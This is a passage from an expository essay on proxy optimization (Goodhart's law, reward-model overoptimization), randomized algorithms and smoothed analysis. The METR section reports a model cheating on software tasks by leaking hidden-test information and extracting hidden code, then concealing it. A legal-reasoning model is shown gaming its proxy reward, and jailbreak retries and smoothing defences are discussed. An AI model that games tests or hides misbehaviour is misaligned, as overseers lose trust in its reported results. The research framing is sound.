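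The scorer is the system that fails here. Its score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the scorer fails when it rates an option far too highly.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company has to choose one of 1,000 projects that are all equally good, although nobody knows this. An analyst estimates the value of each project, and her errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her average error across all the projects will be close to zero. But the project with the highest estimate is the one she overestimated most, and the largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average.

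If an estimate counts as a failure when it is more than 3 units too high, about one estimate in 740 fails. The chosen project's estimate fails whenever any of the 1,000 estimates does, which happens 74% of the time.

Smith and Winkler analysed this effect and proposed a remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The winner's curse in auctions has a similar mathematical structure, according to a statistics blog discussion also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026). For example, the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

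The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three units apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07, and the best option wins 98% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two overestimates because of a simulation error.

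The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before relying on it. If true values and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, the best guess at an option's true value is

average + (estimate − average) · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If values and errors vary equally, the best-looking of 1,000 projects has an estimate about 4.6 units above average and a true value about 2.3 units above average, so choosing by the estimates was still worthwhile. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that correcting for this kind of overestimate requires a trustworthy prior distribution over the true values, and that the calculation is often infeasible.

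### Three forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind this. In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but if the noise is normally distributed, the true value still rises with the proxy.

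In the *extremal* form, selection reaches options for which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 over the model's ordinary output, but the worst answer has the highest score.

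Suppose a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n sampling*. The averages are then:

| Answers drawn | Average score of the answer kept | Average quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality improves up to four draws, because the program usually finds the better of the two ordinary answers. From 19 draws on, the rare answer turns up so often that the result is worse than a single random draw. The average score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would see steady improvement.

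In the *adversarial* form, another agent knows which proxy people use and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly untrue, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to claim the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras. The number of dead cobras might have been a good measure of progress before the bounty, because nobody was breeding them. A proxy's past accuracy is weak evidence that it will stay accurate if an agent can create options that were absent from the data.

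Such an agent can also arise within the search itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search over a rich enough space of plans or programs is bound to include some that manipulate the proxy. These may not appear until the search becomes powerful.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Language-model developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimization goes too far.

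Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

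The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, measured in nats. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: d·(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the optimization method and the proxy model. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, a divergence of about 6 nats, then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

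Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Penalizing divergence only had the effect of stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. The two methods needed different amounts of divergence to reach the same gold score, so a budget in nats that suits one may not suit the other.

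Independent normal noise would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so it can't explain why the score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length doesn't help. The experiment leaves out any gap between the judges' labels and what people want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

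*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which researchers trained a legal-reasoning model to maximize a proxy reward. The reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh human judgments of the optimized answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimization, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

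### Errors too large for a divergence limit

A limit on KL divergence is meant to keep the language model close to the answers on which the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this limit can fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential function.

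For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion, and their average size is two million. If the language model raises their probability to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by 20 units. The two-group formula used earlier gives a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the errors followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same gain would require at least 17 nats.

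The new model behaves like the original on all but one in 100,000 answers, so the average true value of its answers hardly changes, as long as true value is not also heavy-tailed. "Catastrophic" here means that a huge gain in reward brings no gain in true value. The theorem shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty will more likely increase both reward and divergence, but that a fixed cap on divergence could well lead to the failure.

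If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the result reverses. As developers relax the penalty, the true value rises without limit, assuming it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of true value and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

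El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether further optimization becomes useless (which they call the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version without the independence assumption.

Another approach is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily. In the example with the trillion-to-one errors, the average log ratio is 0.00015, but the average ratio is about 101, so a penalty based on the average ratio would reflect the change. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies this remedy. Its experiments use rewards that the researchers made heavy-tailed, because common reward models often look light-tailed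 on familiar prompts. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a related method by Khalaf and colleagues for best-of-n sampling, which estimates the shape of the tail and adjusts how cautiously it selects.

A score with an upper limit can't have heavy tails, but it can still be highest for a bad option. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sets two railway switches. Its scores match people's values for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest score to the setting that makes two trains collide.

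Cross and colleagues prove a general version for values that vary continuously over a bounded world. For any sampling distribution that has a probability density, some proxy is nearly right almost everywhere and still gives its highest score to the worst possible state, however strictly "nearly" and "almost" are defined. They construct the proxy by adding a spike to the true values at that state, thin enough that random samples almost never hit it. They acknowledge that such a proxy is unnatural and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

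### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

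| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

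The hidden tests may still measure honest work well, since a programmer who tries to solve the task and passes them has probably solved it. A pass is weaker evidence that the task is solved when the model has also looked for other ways to pass. A scorer's accuracy on honest work can therefore overstate its accuracy on work optimized against it.

Training that rewards passing tests would favour any undetected way of passing them, so it could produce cheating that nobody intended. METR's post does not establish why the model cheated, and METR notes that prompts and task instructions can affect the cheating rate. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, which is closer to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law than to a chance error in the scorer.

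### When a proxy remains useful

Mild optimization often improves the true result, as it did at first in Gao and colleagues' experiments and in the three-answer example. How much optimization is safe depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options, and on how easily the optimizer can reach the options with the largest errors.

Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, by the earlier argument about a chooser with a limited number of draws. Quantilizers have a similar cap, but reinforcement learning has no such cap because it can keep making a high-scoring answer more likely until the model gives it every time.

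Optimizers do not always exploit a flawed reward. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tested a program that adjusts the control rules around a language-model agent. The program found real improvements on tasks with an exact check for success. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site whose reward is easier to exploit, it found no general rule worth adopting and made no change.

However, success under mild optimization is weak evidence of success under stronger optimization. Demski and Garrabrant warn that there may be little or no sign of an extremal failure until the optimizer is strong enough to reach it. Developers who tested the three-answer example with one, two, three and four draws would see quality improve with each added draw, and could easily conclude that a hundred draws would be even better.

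## Putting the randomness in the system instead of in the inputs

The four-premise argument depends on an input that reliably makes the system fail. A designer can remove such inputs by having the system make random choices that outsiders can't see. Programmers have long done this with hash tables, which software uses to look things up quickly.

### How an attacker slows a hash table

A hash table stores items in numbered buckets. A *hash function* turns each item's key, such as a name, into a bucket number, so the program needs to search only one bucket. When a new key arrives, the program compares it with the keys already in its bucket to check for a duplicate.

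Suppose a program inserts 10,000 keys into 10,000 buckets and compares two keys only if they share a bucket. Ordinary keys spread out, so about one in 10,000 of the 49,995,000 pairs shares a bucket, and the program makes about 5,000 comparisons. If every key goes into the same bucket, it makes about 50 million. Random keys would all share a bucket with probability 10⁻³⁹⁹⁹⁶, so random testing would never reveal the problem.

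Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how to produce such keys for real software. The hash function in the programming language Perl updated a 32-bit number after reading each character of a string. In half an hour, they found 46 eight-letter strings that returned this number to its starting value of zero. Joining any of these strings end to end also gives zero, so joining three at a time gave them about 97,000 different keys with the same hash value.

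Inserting 90,000 of these keys took Perl 5.6.1 nearly two hours. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, inserted the same keys in under two seconds. Keys built for 5.8.0 slowed it just as badly but did not slow 5.6.1.

Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intruders. Bro took 44.5 minutes to process about 64,000 chosen packets, compared with less than a minute for random ones. By sending packets at less than the speed of a dial-up modem, they made Bro miss 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect, so a second attack could have gone unnoticed.

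A stronger fixed hash function would not have solved the problem. Cryptographic functions such as MD5 produce long outputs that rarely coincide, but a hash table reduces each output to a bucket number. With about 512,000 buckets, Crosby and Wallach could still find, by trial and error, five keys a second that fell in the same bucket. Some other data structures, such as red-black trees, have no slow inputs. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommended choosing the hash function at random.

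### Universal hashing

Carter and Wegman introduced *universal hashing* in the late 1970s. The program has a family of hash functions and picks one at random, independently of the keys. A family is universal if, for every two different keys x and y and a table with m buckets,

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ 1/m,

where the probability is over the choice of the function h. In one of their constructions, the program multiplies each piece of the key by its own secret random number, adds the results and a random constant, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime.

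If someone fixes any 10,000 keys before the program picks its function, each of the 49,995,000 pairs has at most a 1/10,000 chance of sharing a bucket when there are 10,000 buckets, so the program makes at most about 5,000 comparisons on average. This is the same figure as for ordinary keys, but it now holds for every set of keys fixed in advance. Lecture notes from Stanford use the same calculation to show that the bucket of any stored key holds fewer than two keys on average.

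The guarantee allows bad luck to be more likely than it was for random keys. Because the average is at most 5,000 comparisons, the probability of making all 50 million is at most one in 10,000. A universal family limits only the chance that any two keys collide, and some families can do no better than this bound for some sets of keys. The extra computation is modest. In Crosby and Wallach's tests on data too large for the processor's fast memory, one universal function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the crudest fixed function.

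Choosing the function at random changes the guarantee from "fast for most inputs" to "for any given input, fast on most coin tosses." No single function is fast for every input. As MIT's *Universal and Perfect Hashing* puts it, "we could always feed some bad input to a specific function." With 100 million possible keys and 10,000 buckets, at least 10,000 keys must map to the same bucket, and an input made up of those keys would be slow.

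So a failure set exists again once the program has picked its function. The first premise fails only for someone who must choose the keys without knowing which function the program picked. The University of Edinburgh's *Hashing Functions* explicitly assumes an adversary who knows the algorithm but not its random choices. In this respect, a hash table is more like the version of System A in which the manufacturer picks each unit's bad input at random than like System B, which draws new random numbers for every input. In that version of System A, twenty answers can be enough to find the bad input.

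### What randomization can achieve

Andrew Yao showed in 1977 how to calculate the best worst-case guarantee that randomization can give. He considered a game in which one player picks a program and the other picks an input. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, state his principle for the probability of error. In the notation of failures, it is

min over R of max over x of Pr[R fails on x] = max over μ of min over A of Pr[A fails on an input drawn from μ].

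R ranges over randomized programs, x over inputs, μ over distributions of inputs, and A over deterministic programs. The left side is the failure probability of the best randomized program on its worst input. The right side is the failure rate of the best deterministic program under the hardest distribution of inputs.

Suppose a designer has a million versions of System A, each failing on a different one of the million inputs. If the designer picks a version uniformly at random, every input fails with probability one in a million. If the other player draws inputs uniformly, every version has a failure rate of one in a million. Both sides of the equation are therefore 10⁻⁶, and no other way of picking the version can lower the worst-case failure probability.

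Half of the principle is easy to prove. Suppose every available deterministic program fails at least 5% of the time under some distribution μ. A randomized program is a random choice among them, so it also fails at least 5% of the time under μ. Its failure probability on its worst input is at least as high as this average, so it is also at least 5%. In the extreme case, all the programs fail on the same input, and choosing among them at random gives no protection against it.

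The principle does not turn an ordinary failure rate into a guarantee, because μ has to be the hardest distribution, which does not have to resemble ordinary use. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the randomized program. Each version of System A has a failure rate of one in a million under the hardest distribution but fails every time on its own bad input.

The hardest distribution also depends on the error level. Ben-David and Blais explain that a distribution can make a problem hard to solve reliably yet easy to solve slightly better than by guessing, for instance by occasionally supplying a trivial input. But they prove that, for yes/no problems in many models of computation, one distribution is hard at every error level.

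The best random choice may involve an enormous number of programs, but a nearly optimal one needs far fewer. Lipton and Young show in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that choosing uniformly from a suitable list of ln(N)/(2ε²) programs gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case failure probability, where N is the number of inputs. For a million inputs and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 2,800 programs.

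### When the answers reveal the random choices

Universal hashing protects against an oblivious adversary, who fixes all the keys in advance, but an adaptive attacker may learn about the hash function from the program's behaviour. If a key takes slightly longer than usual to insert, its bucket is probably fuller. An attacker who could measure this precisely enough could collect keys that fall in the same bucket, at about 10,000 tries per key. Randomness is useless against an adversary who can predict every random number.

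Attacks on *sketches*, which are short summaries of large datasets, show how much ordinary answers can reveal. Suppose a trader tracks the total orders for each of n shares. Instead of storing all n totals, a *linear sketch* stores r weighted sums of them, using weights picked at random in advance. The program can use these sums to estimate the overall size of the list of totals, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. The estimate is very likely to be good for any list fixed in advance.

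If a competitor knew the weights, he could find a list of large totals for which every weighted sum is zero. The program could not distinguish it from a list of zeros, so it would have to be wrong about one of them. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, showed how to learn enough about the weights from the answers alone:

1. The attacker submits many random lists and asks whether each is large or small.
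2. The program sees only the weighted sums, so it is slightly more likely to answer "large" when a list happens to line up with the weights. The attacker keeps the lists that got this answer.
3. He calculates the direction that these lists have most in common, which lies almost entirely within the space that the weights span.
4. He looks for further directions in the same way, until so few remain unknown that the program must often be wrong.

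The number of queries grows only polynomially with r. The attack works on every linear sketch unless r is almost as large as n, in which case the sketch saves almost no space. It still works if the program adds randomness to its answers or has unlimited computing time. Cryptography that is secure only against polynomial-time attackers can't prevent it, because the attack runs in polynomial time.

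Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *One Attack to Rule Them All*, found a similar weakness in *cardinality sketches*, which estimate how many different items a set contains. For example, a website can hash each visitor's address to a number between 0 and 1 and store only the smallest. With 99 different visitors, the smallest number is about 1/100 on average, and repeat visits don't change it. Storing k such numbers from different hash functions makes the estimate more accurate. The chance of a bad estimate for a fixed set falls exponentially with k, so one sketch can handle exponentially many sets if they are all fixed in advance.

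The attacker submits random sets of addresses and asks whether each set is above a certain size. Whenever the answer is yes, the attacker gives every address in the set a point. Addresses with unusually small hash values make a set look large, so they tend to score highest. The attacker includes the highest-scoring addresses in every later set. Eventually those addresses almost entirely determine the sketch, and the program can't tell a large set from a small one. For this kind of sketch, the attack takes about k² queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, however the program calculates its answers. Earlier attacks on the standard way of calculating them needed only about k queries.

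### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair is to use new random choices for every query. A program can keep k independent sketches of the same data and use each one once, which allows about k adaptive queries. Cohen, Nelson and colleagues describe two ways to raise this to about k². One answers each query from a randomly selected sketch. The other uses *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that the answers reveal little about any one sketch's random choices.

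A system can't always make new random choices. A hash table still has its keys, so it can pick a new function and insert them again. But Hardt and Woodruff point out that a program that has kept only the sketch can't compute a new sketch from it. Organizations also combine cardinality sketches from different places and times, which works only if all the sketches use the same hash functions.

Secret keys can make a hash function unpredictable, and cryptographic generators can stretch a few random bits into many. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) studied how many random bits a program needs to reuse a holdout set. With n data points, randomized programs can answer about n² adaptive questions. Against an analyst with unlimited computing power, a deterministic program can fail after about n questions, and b secret random bits can extend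 this only to about n + b. If the analyst has limited computing power, even a deterministic program can answer about n² questions by extracting a few random bits from the data and stretching them with a cryptographic generator. The generator does not raise the limit of about n² questions.

Making the random choice after the attacker has acted can also offset what the attacker knows. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) considers attackers who corrupt part of a dataset, some of whom must choose the corruption before the data is drawn, while others see the data first. Blanc and Valiant propose collecting a much larger dataset and running the original algorithm on a random part of it, selected after the attacker has finished. The algorithm then does almost as well as it would against an attacker who couldn't see the data. Their bound on the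 size of the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the original size, and that much data could be hard to collect. Some increase is unavoidable, because they also give a task that requires roughly the square of the original number of data points once the attacker can see them.

### Randomized defences for learned models

Suppose a defence picks one of ten image classifiers at random. If it picks once and keeps the choice secret, an attacker may need only a few informative answers to work out which of the ten it is using. If it picks again for every image, past answers don't reveal the next choice. But an attacker with copies of the classifiers can search for an image that fools nine of them, which will succeed 90% of the time. Random selection helps only to the extent that the classifiers fail on different inputs.

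Learned models often fail on the same inputs. The same deceptive pop-ups fooled the different web-browsing agents, so choosing among those agents at random would probably have given little protection.

Randomness can even help an attacker who can retry. A deterministic language model that refuses a request will refuse the same request every time, but a model whose output is partly random may eventually comply.

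Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested on ImageNet, avoids this problem because it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, so a rare unlucky draw can't decide the result. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier and all past noise, as long as they can't predict the new noise.

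## Smoothed analysis, or worst-case inputs with a little noise

Randomness can also enter between the attacker and the system. The argument's second premise is that the chooser can supply any input, but someone aiming a physical input may miss slightly. Suppose System A's million inputs are the positions of a dial that turns all the way round, and vibration leaves the dial at any of the 10,000 positions around the one the attacker picked, with equal probability. An attacker who aims for the one bad position then makes the system fail once in 10,000 tries on average, instead of every time.

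Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, turned this idea into a way of judging algorithms. Let C(x) be the cost of input x, such as the running time. The usual measures are the worst case, which is the maximum of C(x), and the average case, which is the mean of C(x) when x comes from some distribution. The *smoothed* cost combines them:

max over x of the average of C(x + σ·‖x‖·g).

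Here g is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and σ sets the size of the noise relative to the input. The attacker picks x, and the average is over the noise alone. The smoothed complexity approaches the worst case as σ shrinks to zero, and becomes an average over random inputs when σ is large enough that the noise is much bigger than x.

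To apply this to failures, let C(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The smoothed cost is then the highest failure probability an attacker can reach by choosing where to aim. It depends on how the failing inputs are arranged as well as on how many there are, as different versions of the dial show:

| Failing positions | Random position | Attacker's aim, with vibration | Attacker's aim, no vibration |
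|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 10,000, evenly spaced | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 10,000 in a row | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### The simplex puzzle

Spielman and Teng wanted to explain the success of the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947. It solves *linear programs*, such as finding the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with limited labour and materials. The permitted mixes form a many-sided solid, and if there is a best mix, one lies at a corner. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes.

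In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs for which it grows exponentially. Their solid is a squashed cube. With 50 variables it has about 10¹⁵ corners, and some versions of the method visit all of them. Researchers have since found similar constructions for almost every fixed rule for choosing the next corner.

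Borgwardt, Smale and others proved that versions of the simplex method are fast on average on random linear programs. These results did not settle the matter, because real programs have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng quote the mathematician Alan Edelman, who warned against thinking of a random matrix as a typical one. An average over all random programs also provides almost no information about the programs close to a particular real one, because they make up an exponentially small share of the total.

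Spielman and Teng proved that, for every linear program, a version of the simplex method takes a polynomial number of steps on average after normal noise with a small standard deviation σ disturbs the constraints. Their bound was about σ⁻³⁰·d⁵⁵·n⁸⁶, where d is the number of variables and n is the number of constraints. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reduced it to about σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4). For 10 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, the first formula gives about 10²⁸⁷ steps and the second about 80,000, ignoring constant factors.

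Making the noise a hundred times smaller raises the newer bound only tenfold. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on σ, at least for programs with very many constraints. They got part of their improvement by letting the algorithm pick one of its search directions at random, so the result relies on randomness in the algorithm as well as in the input.

### Why noise removes the slow cases

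The version of the simplex method in these proofs follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a flat surface. The shadow is a polygon, and the method takes at most as many steps as the polygon has corners. The turns at the corners add up to 360 degrees, so if each turn is at least one degree, there are at most 360 corners. A shadow with exponentially many corners must therefore have many that are almost flat.

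We can write each constraint's coefficients as an arrow. A corner is almost flat only if, among the constraints that meet there, one arrow lies almost in the plane that the others span. If we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the coefficients, the tip of an arrow lands within a distance ε of any fixed plane with probability at most about 0.8·ε/σ. For σ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is less than one in 10,000, wherever the attacker put the arrow and in any number of dimensions.

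In a 2002 survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng use this step in a short proof that noise rarely leaves a matrix nearly singular, which is the algebraic counterpart of a flat corner. The full proof for the simplex method is much longer, partly because the noise also affects which corners the method visits.

According to the survey, the name comes from slightly blurring a plot of running time against input. The smoothed running time is the height of the highest peak left after blurring, which flattens narrow spikes but preserves the height of broad plateaus.

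### Smooth adversaries

Later researchers replaced the added noise with a more general condition on the input's distribution. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) lets the attacker choose any distribution whose density never exceeds 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, not a standard deviation, and a smaller σ gives the attacker more control.

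This is the earlier cap on the density ratio with L = 1/σ. A failure set that has probability p under the uniform distribution therefore has probability at most p/σ under the attacker's distribution. For p = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁴. Vibration prevents the dial attacker from making any position more than 100 times as likely as usual, and he reaches this bound exactly.

The comparison can use a base distribution other than the uniform one. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) extends its results to any known base distribution, and *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024) studies learning when the base distribution is unknown. Engineers could therefore use P, the reference distribution under which they measured the failure rate, as the base distribution.

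Haghtalab and colleagues also allow the attacker to choose each new distribution after seeing all earlier inputs and the algorithm's decisions. If the failure set stays the same, the bound applies to every attempt. If that bound is 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most 10%.

For more complicated kinds of failure, Haghtalab and colleagues show that a smooth attacker is hardly stronger than someone who picks from a modest number of random inputs. If we draw inputs uniformly and accept each one with probability σ times its density ratio, an accepted input has exactly the attacker's distribution. Each draw has a chance σ of being accepted, so when σ is 0.01, a thousand draws include at least one accepted input about 99.996% of the time. They use this comparison to extend guarantees for random inputs to adaptive attackers, including guarantees for online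 learning.

Noise that looks substantial may still limit the density too loosely to be useful. Normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 on a single number between 0 and 1 limits the density to about four times the uniform density. Independent noise of the same size on all 3,072 numbers in a small colour image limits it only to about 10¹⁸⁴⁶ times the uniform density. No realistic failure rate is low enough to make p/σ informative in that case. The simplex result avoids this problem because it uses the shape of the bad set, which is thin in at least one direction, as well as its total probability.

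### Failures that survive the noise

In the earlier image example, the failure set is not thin. At σ = 0.1, 1% of the photograph's noisy copies fell beyond a flat boundary 0.23 away from it. An attacker who shifts the photograph by 0.47 towards that boundary makes 99% of the noisy copies fail, although the shift is less than a tenth of the noise's typical length.

Attackers can search for such inputs by simulating the noise and keeping the input that fails most often across many noisy copies. People who make patches to fool cameras use the same approach to cope with changes in angle and lighting.

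*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium remains hard even when the noise in the payoffs stays a constant size as the game grows, unless an efficient algorithm exists for a whole class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Experts had conjectured that noise in the payoffs would make equilibria easy to find.

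The construction replaces each payoff in a hard game with a large block of copies. If a block has 10,000 entries and the players spread their choices evenly over it, the independent noise averages out to about a hundredth of its original size. The construction then adds a random game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which forces the players to spread their choices. An attacker who can repeat the important part of an input may be able to cancel independent noise in the same way.

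### Whether real inputs are noisy

Even for the simplex method, the noise may not resemble anything in real inputs. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most practical linear programs are non-zero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them non-zero. Spielman and Teng had suggested disturbing only the non-zero coefficients. But Bach and colleagues show that a version of Klee and Minty's program stays hard even when this noise is fairly large, because the construction works for a range of coefficients, which don't have to equal one another.

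They also question whether the noise can represent measurement error. In one standard test problem, independently changing a constraint's irregular-looking coefficients by 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. Those coefficients probably depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

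Bach and colleagues propose studying the software as well as its inputs. Commercial solvers tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, and some deliberately perturb the constraints' limits. With these features and some assumptions about how users scale their data, the simplex method again takes polynomial time on average. Because the noise comes from the solver, this explanation does not depend on the user's data being imprecise.

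Digital inputs often have no natural noise. A camera adds noise to its images, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly, but a text prompt reaches a language model as the attacker typed it. The bank thief's encoder wrote the account number he wanted, and Crosby and Wallach's packets delivered the keys that slowed the hash table. For such systems, the second premise holds unless the defender adds noise.

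### Noise and learned systems

Probabilistic robustness, the standard Robey and colleagues used for image classifiers, uses part of this approach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares it to smoothed analysis because both require good behaviour under most disturbances rather than all. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses probabilistic robustness as a training objective and credits the underlying measure to Webb and colleagues (2018). *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the standard to medical images.

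These measures add noise to an unaltered image. In smoothed analysis, the attacker alters the image before the noise is added. A classifier can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because the attacker can move the image to a place where the classifier gets most of the surrounding points wrong. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends a measure of the first kind mainly for benign settings, where nobody alters the image first.

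To estimate the smoothed failure probability, testers would have to search for the worst permitted alteration, add fresh noise to the altered input, and count the failures. As in other adaptive tests, the search might miss the worst alteration.

Some defences add noise to prompts. SmoothLLM, for example, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and refuses if the model refuses most of them. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proves a guarantee for defences of this kind. The guarantee requires alterations strong enough to make the model refuse a single altered copy with sufficiently high probability.

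Voting amplifies whichever response is more common. With 11 independent copies, a 70% chance of refusing each copy of a harmful request becomes a 92% chance that the majority refuses, but a 40% chance becomes only 25%. An attacker can therefore try to write a request that remains readable and persuasive after the alterations. Stronger alterations would make this harder but would also damage more of the ordinary prompts.

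### What the specification must state

One version of Spielman and Teng's definition works directly as a probabilistic specification. It requires that, for every input x, the probability that the cost exceeds a stated limit after noise is added is at most ε. The probability is over the noise, so the specification has to describe the noise completely. "Small random errors" is too vague, because independent errors in each pixel and a single error in overall brightness have different effects, even when equally large.

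The assumed noise level also has to match the noise that reaches the system during an attack. Camera noise gives less protection if the attacker uses a large, bright, high-contrast sign, and none if he can upload an image file directly.

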